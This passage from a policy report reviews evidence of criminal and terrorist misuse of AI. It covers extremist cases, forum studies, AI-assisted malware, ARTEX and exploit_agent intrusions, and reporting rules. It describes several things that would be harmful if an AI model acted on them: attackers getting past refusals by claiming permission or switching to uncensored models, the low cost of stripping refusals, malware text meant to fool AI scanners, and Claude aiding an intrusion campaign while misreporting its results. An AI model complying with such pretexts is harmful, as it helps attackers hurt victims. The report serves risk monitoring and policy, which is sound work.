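The main public evidence about violent extremists comes from past plots and attacks. Tech Against Terrorism, which also ran the terrorism benchmark, tracks public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant. In July 2026 its tracker listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. The cases include mass violence other than terrorism, so some attackers may have had no political cause.

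The death toll from these cases doesn't show how many deaths AI caused, because the attackers might have killed the same people without it. The totals also don't show how many cases involved open-weight models. Such cases are probably harder to identify, because a privately run model leaves records only on the suspect's own devices, if anywhere.

GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes three cases from 2025. In January, a person died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas after using AI to help plan it. In May, a 16-year-old used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. In June, police in New York arrested someone for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and the suspect claimed to have used AI to help make it. GNET says it is hard to tell what difference AI made in any of these cases.

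Tech Against Terrorism's director treats arrests and prosecutions as lagging indicators. They also leave out anyone who was never charged. A rising count would be weak evidence of growing danger, because as more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, more attackers will too, and police will check for chatbot use more often. A single case could be more informative than the total if investigators showed that an uncensored model had helped someone do something they had tried and failed to do without it.

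Researchers disagree about how much terrorists will gain from AI. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that it makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, simple tools. Broekaret and Clarke accept that extremists have often benefited from new technology, such as when they recruited on social media before the platforms had moderation teams, but reject the assumption that new tactics must transform terrorist violence. Experts interviewed for *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* point out that would-be attackers can already find bomb-making instructions online without AI.

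Tech Against Terrorism's director agrees with most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. An uncensored model on a private computer is cheap, adaptable and hard to monitor, so it is the kind of tool terrorists have tended to choose.

That argument applies best to small models, since the strongest ones are too large to run on a home computer. A group that prefers simple tools would probably use one of the weaker models, at least until stronger ones can run on ordinary machines.

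The sceptics are probably right about most terrorists, but an unusual group could cause a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, pursued biological weapons even though much simpler ones were available. The fact that most past attacks were ordinary is little reassurance about a group like that.

### Interest in biological and chemical weapons

The forum studies can't show whether interest in using AI for biological or chemical weapons is rare, because none of them set out to measure it. Hughes and colleagues searched for AI terms, Sundriyal and colleagues chose communities devoted to fraud, and Dupont and colleagues searched for malicious uses of AI in general. A thread about poisoning or disease could have appeared in their data only if someone had posted it where hackers and fraudsters gather.

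There is very little public evidence on whether people who want to cause mass casualties are turning to open-weight models for help with biology or chemistry. The three cases that GNET describes involved explosives and a stabbing, and the suspicious biology requests that Anthropic reported in September came through its own closed services. A study of this question would have to cover extremist channels as well as hacking forums. Researchers might have to withhold the most important findings to avoid helping an attacker or exposing an investigation.

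### How much talk and silence are worth

Posting on a forum takes little effort, and much of what people post is about news stories or meant to impress others. Hughes and colleagues regard most discussion of criminal chatbots as a shared pastime with little bearing on the business of crime. A surge of excited posts after a model's release is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become more dangerous.

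A lack of discussion is also hard to interpret. People who have found an effective method may keep it to themselves, and Sophos suggests that some criminals are experimenting quietly. Others have moved to private groups or messaging services. The study by Dupont and colleagues covers only forum threads, although the company that supplied their data was collecting messages from more than 87,000 Telegram channels in November 2025.

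Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would be hard to hide, because someone would start selling tools or advice based on it. This is a good argument about ordinary cybercrime, where selling to other criminals is a large part of the business, but a much weaker one about a terrorist cell or a professional extortion gang, which has little to gain from sharing its methods.

The absence of public posts about an attack is weak evidence that nobody is preparing one. Suppose, for illustration, that a group preparing a major attack with an open-weight model would reveal itself on a public forum 10% of the time, and that equally convincing posts appear 2% of the time when no such group exists. If we start with a 1% probability that such a group exists, seeing a post raises it to about 4.8% (a likelihood ratio of 10/2, or 5), while seeing none lowers it only to about 0.92% (a ratio of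 90/98).

Changes in what experienced users complain about may be a better indicator than the amount of discussion. Up to mid-2026, they found offline models slow and weak. If they began recommending a particular open-weight model for tasks that closed services had refused, and other members reported the same results, the barrier Hughes and colleagues described would probably be weakening. Prices could provide a second check. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for abusive images that mainstream models refuse to make, since a lasting fall could mean that safeguards had become easier to avoid.

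## AI in documented malware and intrusions

Security companies and police can sometimes see how criminals use AI, while forum posts only show what criminals say about it. Intruders leave malicious programs on victims' computers, and some leave their own servers publicly accessible. Investigators find this evidence after the attacks, but it could warn of worse ones if it shows AI doing work that used to limit what attackers could do.

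### Four kinds of involvement

The phrase "AI-powered attack" covers cases with little in common. In the documented ones, AI plays at least one of four parts:

| Involvement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Writing code | A person writes or repairs a malicious program with AI, then attacks in the usual way |
| Malware that calls a model | The malicious program sends requests to a model while it runs and acts on the replies |
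| Agents running an intrusion | A person sets a goal, and AI agents choose and carry out most or all of the steps |
| Finding new flaws | AI finds a weakness that the software's maker does not know about, called a zero-day |

AI controls more of an attack as its role expands from writing code to running the intrusion. Finding new flaws is a separate ability. A person can exploit an AI-discovered flaw by hand, and an agent can break in through a flaw that has been public for years. Defenders would have the most trouble with an agent that could both find new flaws and run intrusions, because it could attack through flaws that nobody had fixed.

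An attacker can use AI in any of these ways without gaining uplift, for example by spending an hour getting a chatbot to write a program that was already free on a forum. To show uplift, investigators need to compare what the attacker did with what they could have done without AI. Four kinds of evidence can help.

Speed is the easiest sign to document, but it means little without knowing how long the same work took before AI. A large number of victims may show that AI removed a limit on the attacker's time, although for decades ordinary scripts have let one person attack thousands of computers. Evidence about the operator's skill is harder to get but more informative, especially if the operator clearly could not have written the program alone. The use of a previously unknown software flaw is a useful sign only if investigators can show that AI found it, because skilled people find new flaws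 too.

Judging how much an open-weight model helped an attacker also requires comparing it with closed services. If a closed service would have given the same help, the open model's only advantages were a lower price, privacy or freedom from account bans.

### Google's reports, November 2025 to November 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers and reports on their use of AI every few months. Five of its reports form the longest public record of how that use has changed.

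Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malware Google had seen call a language model while running. Its main example was PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL steals documents and information about the victim's computer. It requests commands for this from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, instead of having them all written into its code. Malware has stolen documents for decades without AI, so the case shows a new use of AI but little gain in what attackers can do.

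The report listed five families of malware with new AI features, but only two, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, used a model in real operations. QUIETVAULT searched for passwords and keys with AI tools that victims had already installed. Of the other three, FRUITSHELL only contained text meant to mislead AI security scanners. PROMPTFLUX was designed to rewrite its own code with the help of Google's closed model Gemini, but could not yet break into anything. PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment.

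Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that no state-backed hacking group or propaganda operation had yet achieved a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. It described HONESTCUE, malware that obtains part of its code from Gemini and was probably the work of one person or a small group testing an idea. It also found that an underground service claiming to run its own independent model relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed.

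Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit used a flaw in a popular administration program to bypass two-factor authentication. An intruder still needed a valid username and password, so the flaw was less dangerous than one that lets anybody in. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, and Google may have prevented this by alerting the software's maker.

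Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an attack. The program contained long teaching comments, a textbook layout and a severity score that a model had apparently invented. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but a person might have found the flaw and used AI only to write the program. The software's developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Language models are better at noticing such errors than conventional scanning tools are, which is some evidence that a model found the flaw. Google did not name the model and did not believe it was Gemini, so the public record does not show whether it was open or closed.

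Google's September report added a case involving AI agents. A criminal group used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and launch a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The agents handled errors and managed the scanning without constant supervision, CyberInsider reports, and the group obtained thousands of credentials. Google stressed that the techniques were old and that only the attack's speed and the agents' independence were new.

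Measuring how much time AI saved in the six-hour campaign would require knowing how long the same group took to run a similar campaign without AI. The group was also experienced, having planted malicious code in widely used software collections since March, so the case provides little evidence about what AI could do for a beginner.

In September, Google had not seen anyone run a system that found zero-days and attacked real targets with them unaided. In November, it reported a similar system, which analysts found on a server and called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). It watches for patches to widely used software, infers the flaw from each patch, writes an attack and launches it. Google believes the system carried out the first attack that AI ran without any human involvement.

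exploit_agent starts from flaws that software makers have already found and repaired, so it does not overturn the September finding about zero-days. But it matches something researchers had shown in a test, when the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks. Software users who delay installing repairs now have a documented reason to hurry. A file on the server described the system as a pilot, and data from victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. None of this is close to catastrophic scale.

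The November report also counted 22 zero-days that attackers were exploiting in August, compared with 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count cannot show that it did. One month's total can jump for reasons unrelated to AI, and disclosures of flaws of all kinds nearly doubled between January and August (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

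Much of what attackers produce with AI does not work. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most failed to run as claimed. Otto reports that AI had probably written them. Defenders still have to spend time checking such programs, even the broken ones. But anyone who used the number of published attack programs as an indicator would have greatly overestimated the increase in danger.

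### PromptLock, a false alarm

In late August 2025, the security company ESET announced it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. ESET called the program PromptLock and said it ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b locally to write its malicious scripts. News coverage spread quickly, although ESET had not seen the program used in an attack and had said it looked like a proof of concept.

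In early September, it emerged that researchers at New York University had built PromptLock to study whether a language model could run a ransomware attack, and had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site during their tests. ESET corrected its account. Google still listed PromptLock as an experimental proof of concept in its November 2025 table of new AI malware, without mentioning the university.

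ESET described the program accurately, and it could generate attacks with an open-weight model. But the inference that criminals were developing such attacks proved false. The finding was therefore evidence about capability, like a laboratory test, and anyone who counted it as an attempted crime overstated how far misuse had progressed.

Analysts can mistake a research or student project for a criminal attempt when they use public malware collections, because researchers, students and criminals all upload files to them. Waiting for evidence of a victim or a link to known criminals before counting a program as an attempt reduces this risk, but it also gives somewhat less warning. In PromptLock's case, waiting about two weeks would have been enough to avoid the mistake.

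### What attackers' own logs show

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs of attackers' requests to AI coding tools, found by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco. The tools keep these logs on users' own machines, and some attackers had accidentally exposed their machines to the internet. Most threat reports begin with the malware and work backward to the person who made it, so the logs are a more direct source.

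Safeguards seldom stopped these attackers. Most told the model that they had permission, and it complied. When a model refused one attacker, he or she switched to an uncensored version, which did the task. This is rare direct evidence of an offender choosing an uncensored model because a safeguard had worked. Judging from the other logs, attackers often didn't need to switch.

Attackers' existing skill largely determined how much they gained from AI. Experts produced sophisticated tools, while beginners built poorly working programs and could not improve them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that experienced hackers benefited from automating the search for zero-days. Cases involving attackers of intermediate skill are especially useful for judging how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

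One French-speaking operator used AI to turn published research on a known flaw into a system for stealing credentials. The target list contained 9,180 computers, and the operator collected data from 54 of them, about 0.6%. Biasini judges that this person was reasonably good at running intrusions but a weaker programmer, so AI probably supplied skill the operator lacked. Talos recovered the operator's instruction files, tools and output but no conversations with the AI, so the evidence cannot show exactly which parts the operator could have built alone.

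Another operator, who knew a lot about bulk email but little about software, used AI to build and run an entire mailing platform. Throughout the recorded period, the platform failed a security check that mail services use to verify senders, and the AI spent much of its time fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes. The operator got a system that would otherwise have required a programmer, though a competent programmer might have built a better one.

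A third operator had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency. The operator used AI tools across its servers, but Talos found no conversation connecting those tools to the mining software. A count of attackers who use AI would include this operator, which could wrongly suggest that AI was responsible for the 582 hijacked machines.

Axios reports that the attackers mostly used closed models. Talos collected logs from tools that connect to cloud-based AI, which made that result likely. The sample also leaves out attackers careful enough not to expose their own machines.

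### Malware that consults four models

In September 2026, Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Most malware receives orders from a server that the attacker controls, and defenders try to find and block that server. CLOSEDQUORUM has no such server and instead sends the same question to DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Each model picks the next step from a fixed menu, and the program carries out the most popular choice (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*).

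The models add little hacking ability, because the program's author had already decided what the menu would contain. They mainly help conceal the malware, since traffic to a well-known AI service looks more ordinary than traffic to a criminal's server. But using them also makes the malware vulnerable, because it depends on four companies, any of which could detect the requests or cancel the account behind them.

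An attacker could remove that weakness by running an open-weight model on a private server, but defenders would again have a criminal's server to find and block. Running the model on the victim's own computer would avoid both problems, but few victims currently have a machine that could run a capable model without the owner noticing the load. If small models become good enough, this kind of malware could operate without depending on anything outside the victim's network that someone could cut off.

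### ARTEX and the limits of withdrawal

A Chinese engineer published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. The free program directs teams of AI agents through an intrusion, and its author says it was for testing systems with their owners' permission. By August, criminals and state-backed groups were using it against banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies, according to the FBI's November 13 alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

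ARTEX contains no AI model. Users connect it to a closed model such as Claude or GPT, or to an open-weight one such as GLM or Kimi. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that investigators had traced to attackers. The FBI attributes their popularity to their ability, their low price and their lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as security testing. ARTEX is the clearest public case of attackers preferring models from a developer that publishes its weights. However, they may not have needed downloadable weights, since the same features would also attract customers to DeepSeek's hosted service.

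According to the FBI alert, some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, a figure that comes from Microsoft's investigations. The alert also says that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks on several targets at once. That claim is harder to reconcile with the known cases. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for one of the largest. The beginners Talos described had also struggled to get much out of AI, although they were using general coding tools rather than a program built for intrusions.

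The number of victims is also uncertain. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The FBI document says that intruders in a separate attack, on the backup service of the software company ConnectWise, gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. A version of the text published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins at those customers. If the later wording is right, the intruders may have gained access to far fewer customers' systems.

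YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) notes that most of the alert's details come from private companies. The alert therefore does not independently confirm the companies' reports, but the FBI's decision to issue it suggests that officials found them credible.

ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse. Five weeks later, the FBI found that attackers were still using copies, modified versions and a paid edition. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. This count is a poor estimate of the number of attackers because it may include legitimate testers and would miss panels behind firewalls.

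Someone also hid a back door in one widely shared copy of ARTEX. People downloaded that copy about 9,000 times, according to YAC News, and researchers later found 62 installations running it. Criminals who download free tools therefore risk becoming victims themselves. That risk may deter a few, but it doesn't give defenders a reliable way to remove the tool.

Withdrawing ARTEX failed because other people had already copied it, which is also why deleting an uncensored model fails. Providers of closed models could still close the accounts of attackers who relied on those models. Neither the withdrawal nor account closures would stop an attacker who ran both ARTEX and an open-weight model privately.

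### Which models investigators could see

Developers can learn much more about attacks that use a closed model, as two Anthropic disclosures from 2025 show. In August, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its results.

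Anthropic could report these figures because it had the logs, and it could ban the accounts. Attackers have also revealed details of their operations to other closed services. Google describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a program containing the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used that information to disrupt the group's operations.

The other cases vary widely in what anyone besides the attacker could have observed:

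| Case | Model | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two 2025 cases | Closed (Claude) | Anthropic's service |
| PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY (spyware for Android phones) | Closed (Gemini) | Google's service |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Open-weight (Qwen) | Hugging Face's hosted service |
| QUIETVAULT | Depended on the victim's own AI tools | Depended on those tools |
| PromptLock (university experiment) | Open-weight (gpt-oss-20b) | Locally |
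| Criminal zero-day, May 2026 | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Unknown |
| Six-hour credential theft | Not named in the press accounts | Not stated in the press accounts |
| Talos logs | Mostly closed | Mostly cloud services |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Gemini (closed); DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral (developers that also publish weights) | Four commercial services |
| ARTEX attacks | Mostly DeepSeek | Mainly outside providers |
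| exploit_agent | Several, including leading models | Partly hosted, partly local |

Only exploit_agent clearly combined a real attack with a locally run model, which was almost certainly open-weight. Google learned of it because its operators had left a server exposed, so a more careful group could be doing the same thing unnoticed. The table is therefore good evidence that attackers use hosted models, including hosted open-weight ones, but very weak evidence that they rarely run models privately.

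Even a hosted model's logs may not identify who is using it. PROMPTSTEAL's operators probably used stolen access keys, in which case the logs would point to the keys' owners. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal keys to AI services, then using the stolen access to find more keys. Underground prices for stolen AI accounts and credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

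That price rise suggests that attackers still value hosted models, since they would have less reason to buy access if free models they could run privately met their needs. Prices could also have risen because better security made accounts harder to steal. If prices kept falling while AI-assisted attacks kept increasing, that would be a sign that attackers were moving to models nobody can monitor.

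Anthropic detected the state-backed campaign in mid-September 2025. The first known ARTEX attacks, mostly using DeepSeek, came about 11 months later, which gives a rough idea of how long attacks of this kind took to spread beyond closed models. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by only 4 to 7 months. Some of the difference may be because someone had to build and share a program like ARTEX before many attackers could use a capable open-weight model this way. The true delay may also have been shorter, since earlier attacks with privately run open-weight models could have gone undetected.

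### Why threat reports and forum studies disagree

Hughes and colleagues' study of criminal forums found little disruption from AI, while Google described attacks running without people. The two accounts conflict partly because of timing. The forum data end on July 10, 2026, 16 days before ARTEX appeared on GitHub. The study found that criminals hardly discussed using agents to run their operations, which could have been true in early July but out of date by October.

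Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone discovering a flaw with a language model, even though their forum data continue for two months after Google announced the criminals' AI-developed zero-day on May 11. Timing therefore cannot explain why they and Google disagree about new flaws. The two groups were probably watching different people. Google attributed the zero-day to established criminals who were planning a large operation together, and who had good reason to keep a valuable flaw off a public forum.

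Talos and the forum researchers both saw novices struggle to get useful results from AI. The FBI's claim about people with minimal expertise differs from these findings, but it concerns a tool that neither study could have examined.

The sources also cover different parts of the market for criminal AI. In November 2025, Google wrote that this market had matured, citing many advertisements for tools that help with phishing, malware and finding flaws. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that buyers found such products useful and saw few. In February, Google found that one "independent" model was really a set of commercial ones, which is a reason to distrust the advertisements.

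Google and Cisco both sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. On the same day as its November 2026 report, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which presents one of Google's own security products as a defence. But both companies have also published findings that make attackers look less capable, such as Google's statement in February that it had seen no breakthrough and Cisco Talos's account of the failing email platform. Those findings are more credible because they run against the companies' interests, and they make the rest of the reporting somewhat easier to trust.

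The reports' choice of cases may mislead readers more than exaggeration does. Google describes notable incidents, which can prove that something has happened but not how often. Google also sees misuse of Gemini more easily than misuse of any other model, so its reports overrepresent Gemini. Hughes and colleagues read a random sample of threads, which gives a better idea of what is typical but could easily miss a rare and dangerous group.

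Google already has some of the information needed to determine whether intrusions involving AI agents are becoming more common. Its Mandiant unit investigates intrusions and could publish each quarter how many of its cases involved an AI agent, how many did not, and how many it could not classify. A rising share of cases involving agents would be much better evidence of a trend than another striking case.

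## Who watches the signals and what would prompt action

Only Mandiant can read its case files, and such restricted access is typical of the evidence on AI misuse. Other organisations hold other pieces of this evidence. Developers collect it to protect their services, security firms to protect their customers, and those who maintain forum archives to help criminologists study crime.

### What each watcher can see

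| Watcher | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators, such as AISI and CAISI | What a model can do in tests, sometimes before release | Who uses the model, and for what |
| Developers of closed models | Requests, replies and accounts on their own services | Anyone who has moved to an open-weight model |
| Model-hosting platforms | Uploads, altered versions, download counts | Everything after the download |
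| Companies that run open-weight models for customers | Requests and payments, if they keep records | The real user, when the access key is stolen |
| Security firms | Malware, victims' systems, attackers' exposed servers | Often, which model the attacker used |
| Academic forum archives | Years of posts by offenders | Private groups and people who don't post |
| Incident databases | Cases already in the news or sent in by volunteers | Anything that hasn't become public |
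| Police and intelligence services | Seized devices, informants, intercepted messages | Plots that never come to their attention |

Government bodies other than the AI institutes also test models. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on November 18, 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The result shows that refusals fail even on services whose developers can watch every exchange, though it doesn't prove uplift, since a determined person might have written an equally good plan without AI.

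Outsiders can run such tests without a developer's permission. Tech Against Terrorism has published further results since its July pilot, and three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers' models on a 100-point scale, where higher is safer. Z.AI scored 95.3 on blunt requests for chemical or biological harm, almost level with OpenAI's 96.2. On requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice, Z.AI scored 30.3 and OpenAI 68.6, a gap that the blunt requests alone would not have revealed.

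Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers may be the most underused source of warnings about misuse. Most of the attackers who used ARTEX relied on outside providers, and PROMPTSTEAL sent its requests to a hosted model. A company that offers the model as a service receives the text of every request, while one that rents out bare hardware normally sees only who is paying and how heavily the machines are used.

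The remaining gap is private use. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machine, the platform sees the download and security firms or police may later see the attack, but nobody sees what happens in between. For now the gap is widest for small models, because most people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 must rent the hardware, which leaves records. If developers fit the same ability into a model that runs on one graphics card, people will be able to run it without leaving rental records.

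Police can sometimes fill the gap afterwards by searching a suspect's devices. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect had used AI in the planning, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. Such public statements would be far more useful if police routinely said whether the model was open-weight or closed and whether someone had altered it, details that would seldom compromise a prosecution.

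### Who has a duty to report

Three sets of rules matter most as of December 2026:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US executive order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Serious incidents, including a single death | "Critical safety incidents", including harm from a catastrophic risk | Nothing compulsory; they may share models before release |
| Open-weight models | Covered if they pose "systemic risk" | Covered above 10^26 training operations | Covered if the developer volunteers |
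| Foreign developers | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | Not excluded, but hard to fine | Free to ignore it |
| People who alter a released model | Covered only after very heavy retraining | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The European duty gives the earliest warning, because it applies well below catastrophic scale. A developer following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sends a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or within ten days if the model was involved in a death. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. But a developer can report only what it learns about, and Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release. For open-weight models, the Code relies on safeguards before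 release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion of its trillion parameters active at a time:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

A trillion-parameter model therefore reached about a third of the European threshold and 3% of the Californian one. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first. Newer and larger models such as K3 may well have crossed the European threshold.

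People who remove a model's refusals are almost entirely outside the European rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For K2, that would be about 10^24 operations. One published estimate is that removing a strong model's refusals costs about $1,200. If a processor rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that money buys roughly 9 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The threshold makes sense for deciding who has built a substantially new model, but it misses changes that make a model more dangerous with little computation.

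SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse triggers a report only after a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm, which is too late for early warning. The law's other triggers concern unauthorised access to weights, which means little when anyone may download them, and models that escape or deceive their developer. Members of the public can also file reports, so a hospital or a security researcher has somewhere to send evidence about an open-weight model. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

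President Trump's order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", is mainly about hacking. It instructs the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments, working through agencies including the National Security Agency, to set up a process for benchmarking advanced models, according to DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026). Developers and officials then work out together whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model with worrying biological ability but ordinary hacking skill might not be covered. The order also makes AI-enabled cyberattacks a priority for prosecutors, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

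Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. CAISI's published evaluation of GLM-5.2 took 22 days. At that pace, a 30-day period leaves eight days to decide how to respond, and a 14-day period would end before the evaluation was finished. The time matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't correct a mistake after release.

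Participation is voluntary. Tech Policy Press notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to the approval of new medicines. The administration has since finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on September 29 the administration added another executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president spoke in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

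The strongest open-weight models come from China, where rules on generative AI have applied to both open and closed models since 2023. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Britain had no law aimed at open-weight models when they wrote in July 2025, so AISI has had access to models only when developers cooperated or published the weights.

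### How thresholds work, and where they break

A threshold set in advance commits someone to a specific action if a specific thing happens. This matters because people who have spent a year and a lot of money on a model will find reasons to discount a bad test result, and officials who would have to announce an expensive precaution also have reasons to discount it.

Under developers' safety frameworks, a model's test results can lead to restrictions on its use. When OpenAI decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology, for example, it released the model with extra safeguards, including automated monitors that check conversations and the power to suspend accounts. OpenAI could tighten these restrictions later if they proved too weak.

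gpt-oss came out a few weeks later, after OpenAI judged that even its deliberately altered versions stayed below High. Had they reached that level, the monitors and suspensions would have been useless, because they work only on OpenAI's own servers. The company could have delayed the release, removed knowledge from the model or cancelled it. With open weights, nearly all the actions that a threshold can trigger have to happen before publication.

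A test before release, however, measures what the model can do with the tools and methods available at the time. Someone may later find a better way to train it or connect it to better software, and so push it past a threshold it was below when tested. Tse and colleagues' framework has a similar difficulty because it weighs a model's danger against society's resilience. If resilience falls after release, a tolerable risk can become intolerable, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights.

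An article in CTC Sentinel (July 2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, argued for judging models mainly by how readily they help with harmful requests, since developers can test and improve safeguards from one release to the next. This is fair to developers of closed models, but users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models for the price of a laptop. A threshold based on refusals would therefore give officials little information about the version an attacker would run. The article also raises the better question of whether a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards should be released at all.

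One developer's threshold also doesn't bind another. Özcan and colleagues write that one company can publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. They also found that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own framework. Official testing has not yet stopped a release either. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, and the references in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) date the release of the weights to July 27, the scheduled day. K3's results gave no strong reason to stop, so we can't tell from this case what Moonshot would have done with worse ones.

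Thresholds can still be useful after a model's release if they trigger action by defenders, which doesn't require recalling the model. A workable threshold would specify the observation, who confirms it, who acts and how soon. For example, it could require electricity and water regulators to order operators to disconnect exposed equipment within 14 days if AISI finds that an open-weight model can reliably complete its simulated attack on industrial control systems against active defenders. The regulators would need the legal power to do this in advance, and the operators would need to know how to keep the plant running with the equipment offline.

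How sensitive such a threshold should be depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would halve the chance of a $1 billion loss. It pays for itself when the probability of the loss exceeds:

20 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 4%

In the earlier illustration, one signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised a 1% probability to 3.9%. If we treat that as the probability of the loss itself, it falls just short of that threshold. A second signal that partly shared the first one's cause raised it to 5.7%, which would be enough. The main difficulty is estimating the loss. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government put a price on severe AI risks, as it has long required insurers to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The prices would be rough, but officials would have to write down their assumptions before an emergency.

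Without written thresholds, people argue afterwards about what they would have counted. In early October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that no serious attack had been publicly linked to GLM-5.3. He returned to the question on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that some called "Black October". The disclosures were ambiguous evidence, because a surge in newly found flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first. News also broke that week of a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A theft that large would pass the $1 billion threshold, but it would count only if someone showed that a model had materially contributed. Lambert adds that an industry with such a long history of thefts is not the best place to look for new harm. In other words, the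 signal has a low likelihood ratio.

### Predictions about the first major attack

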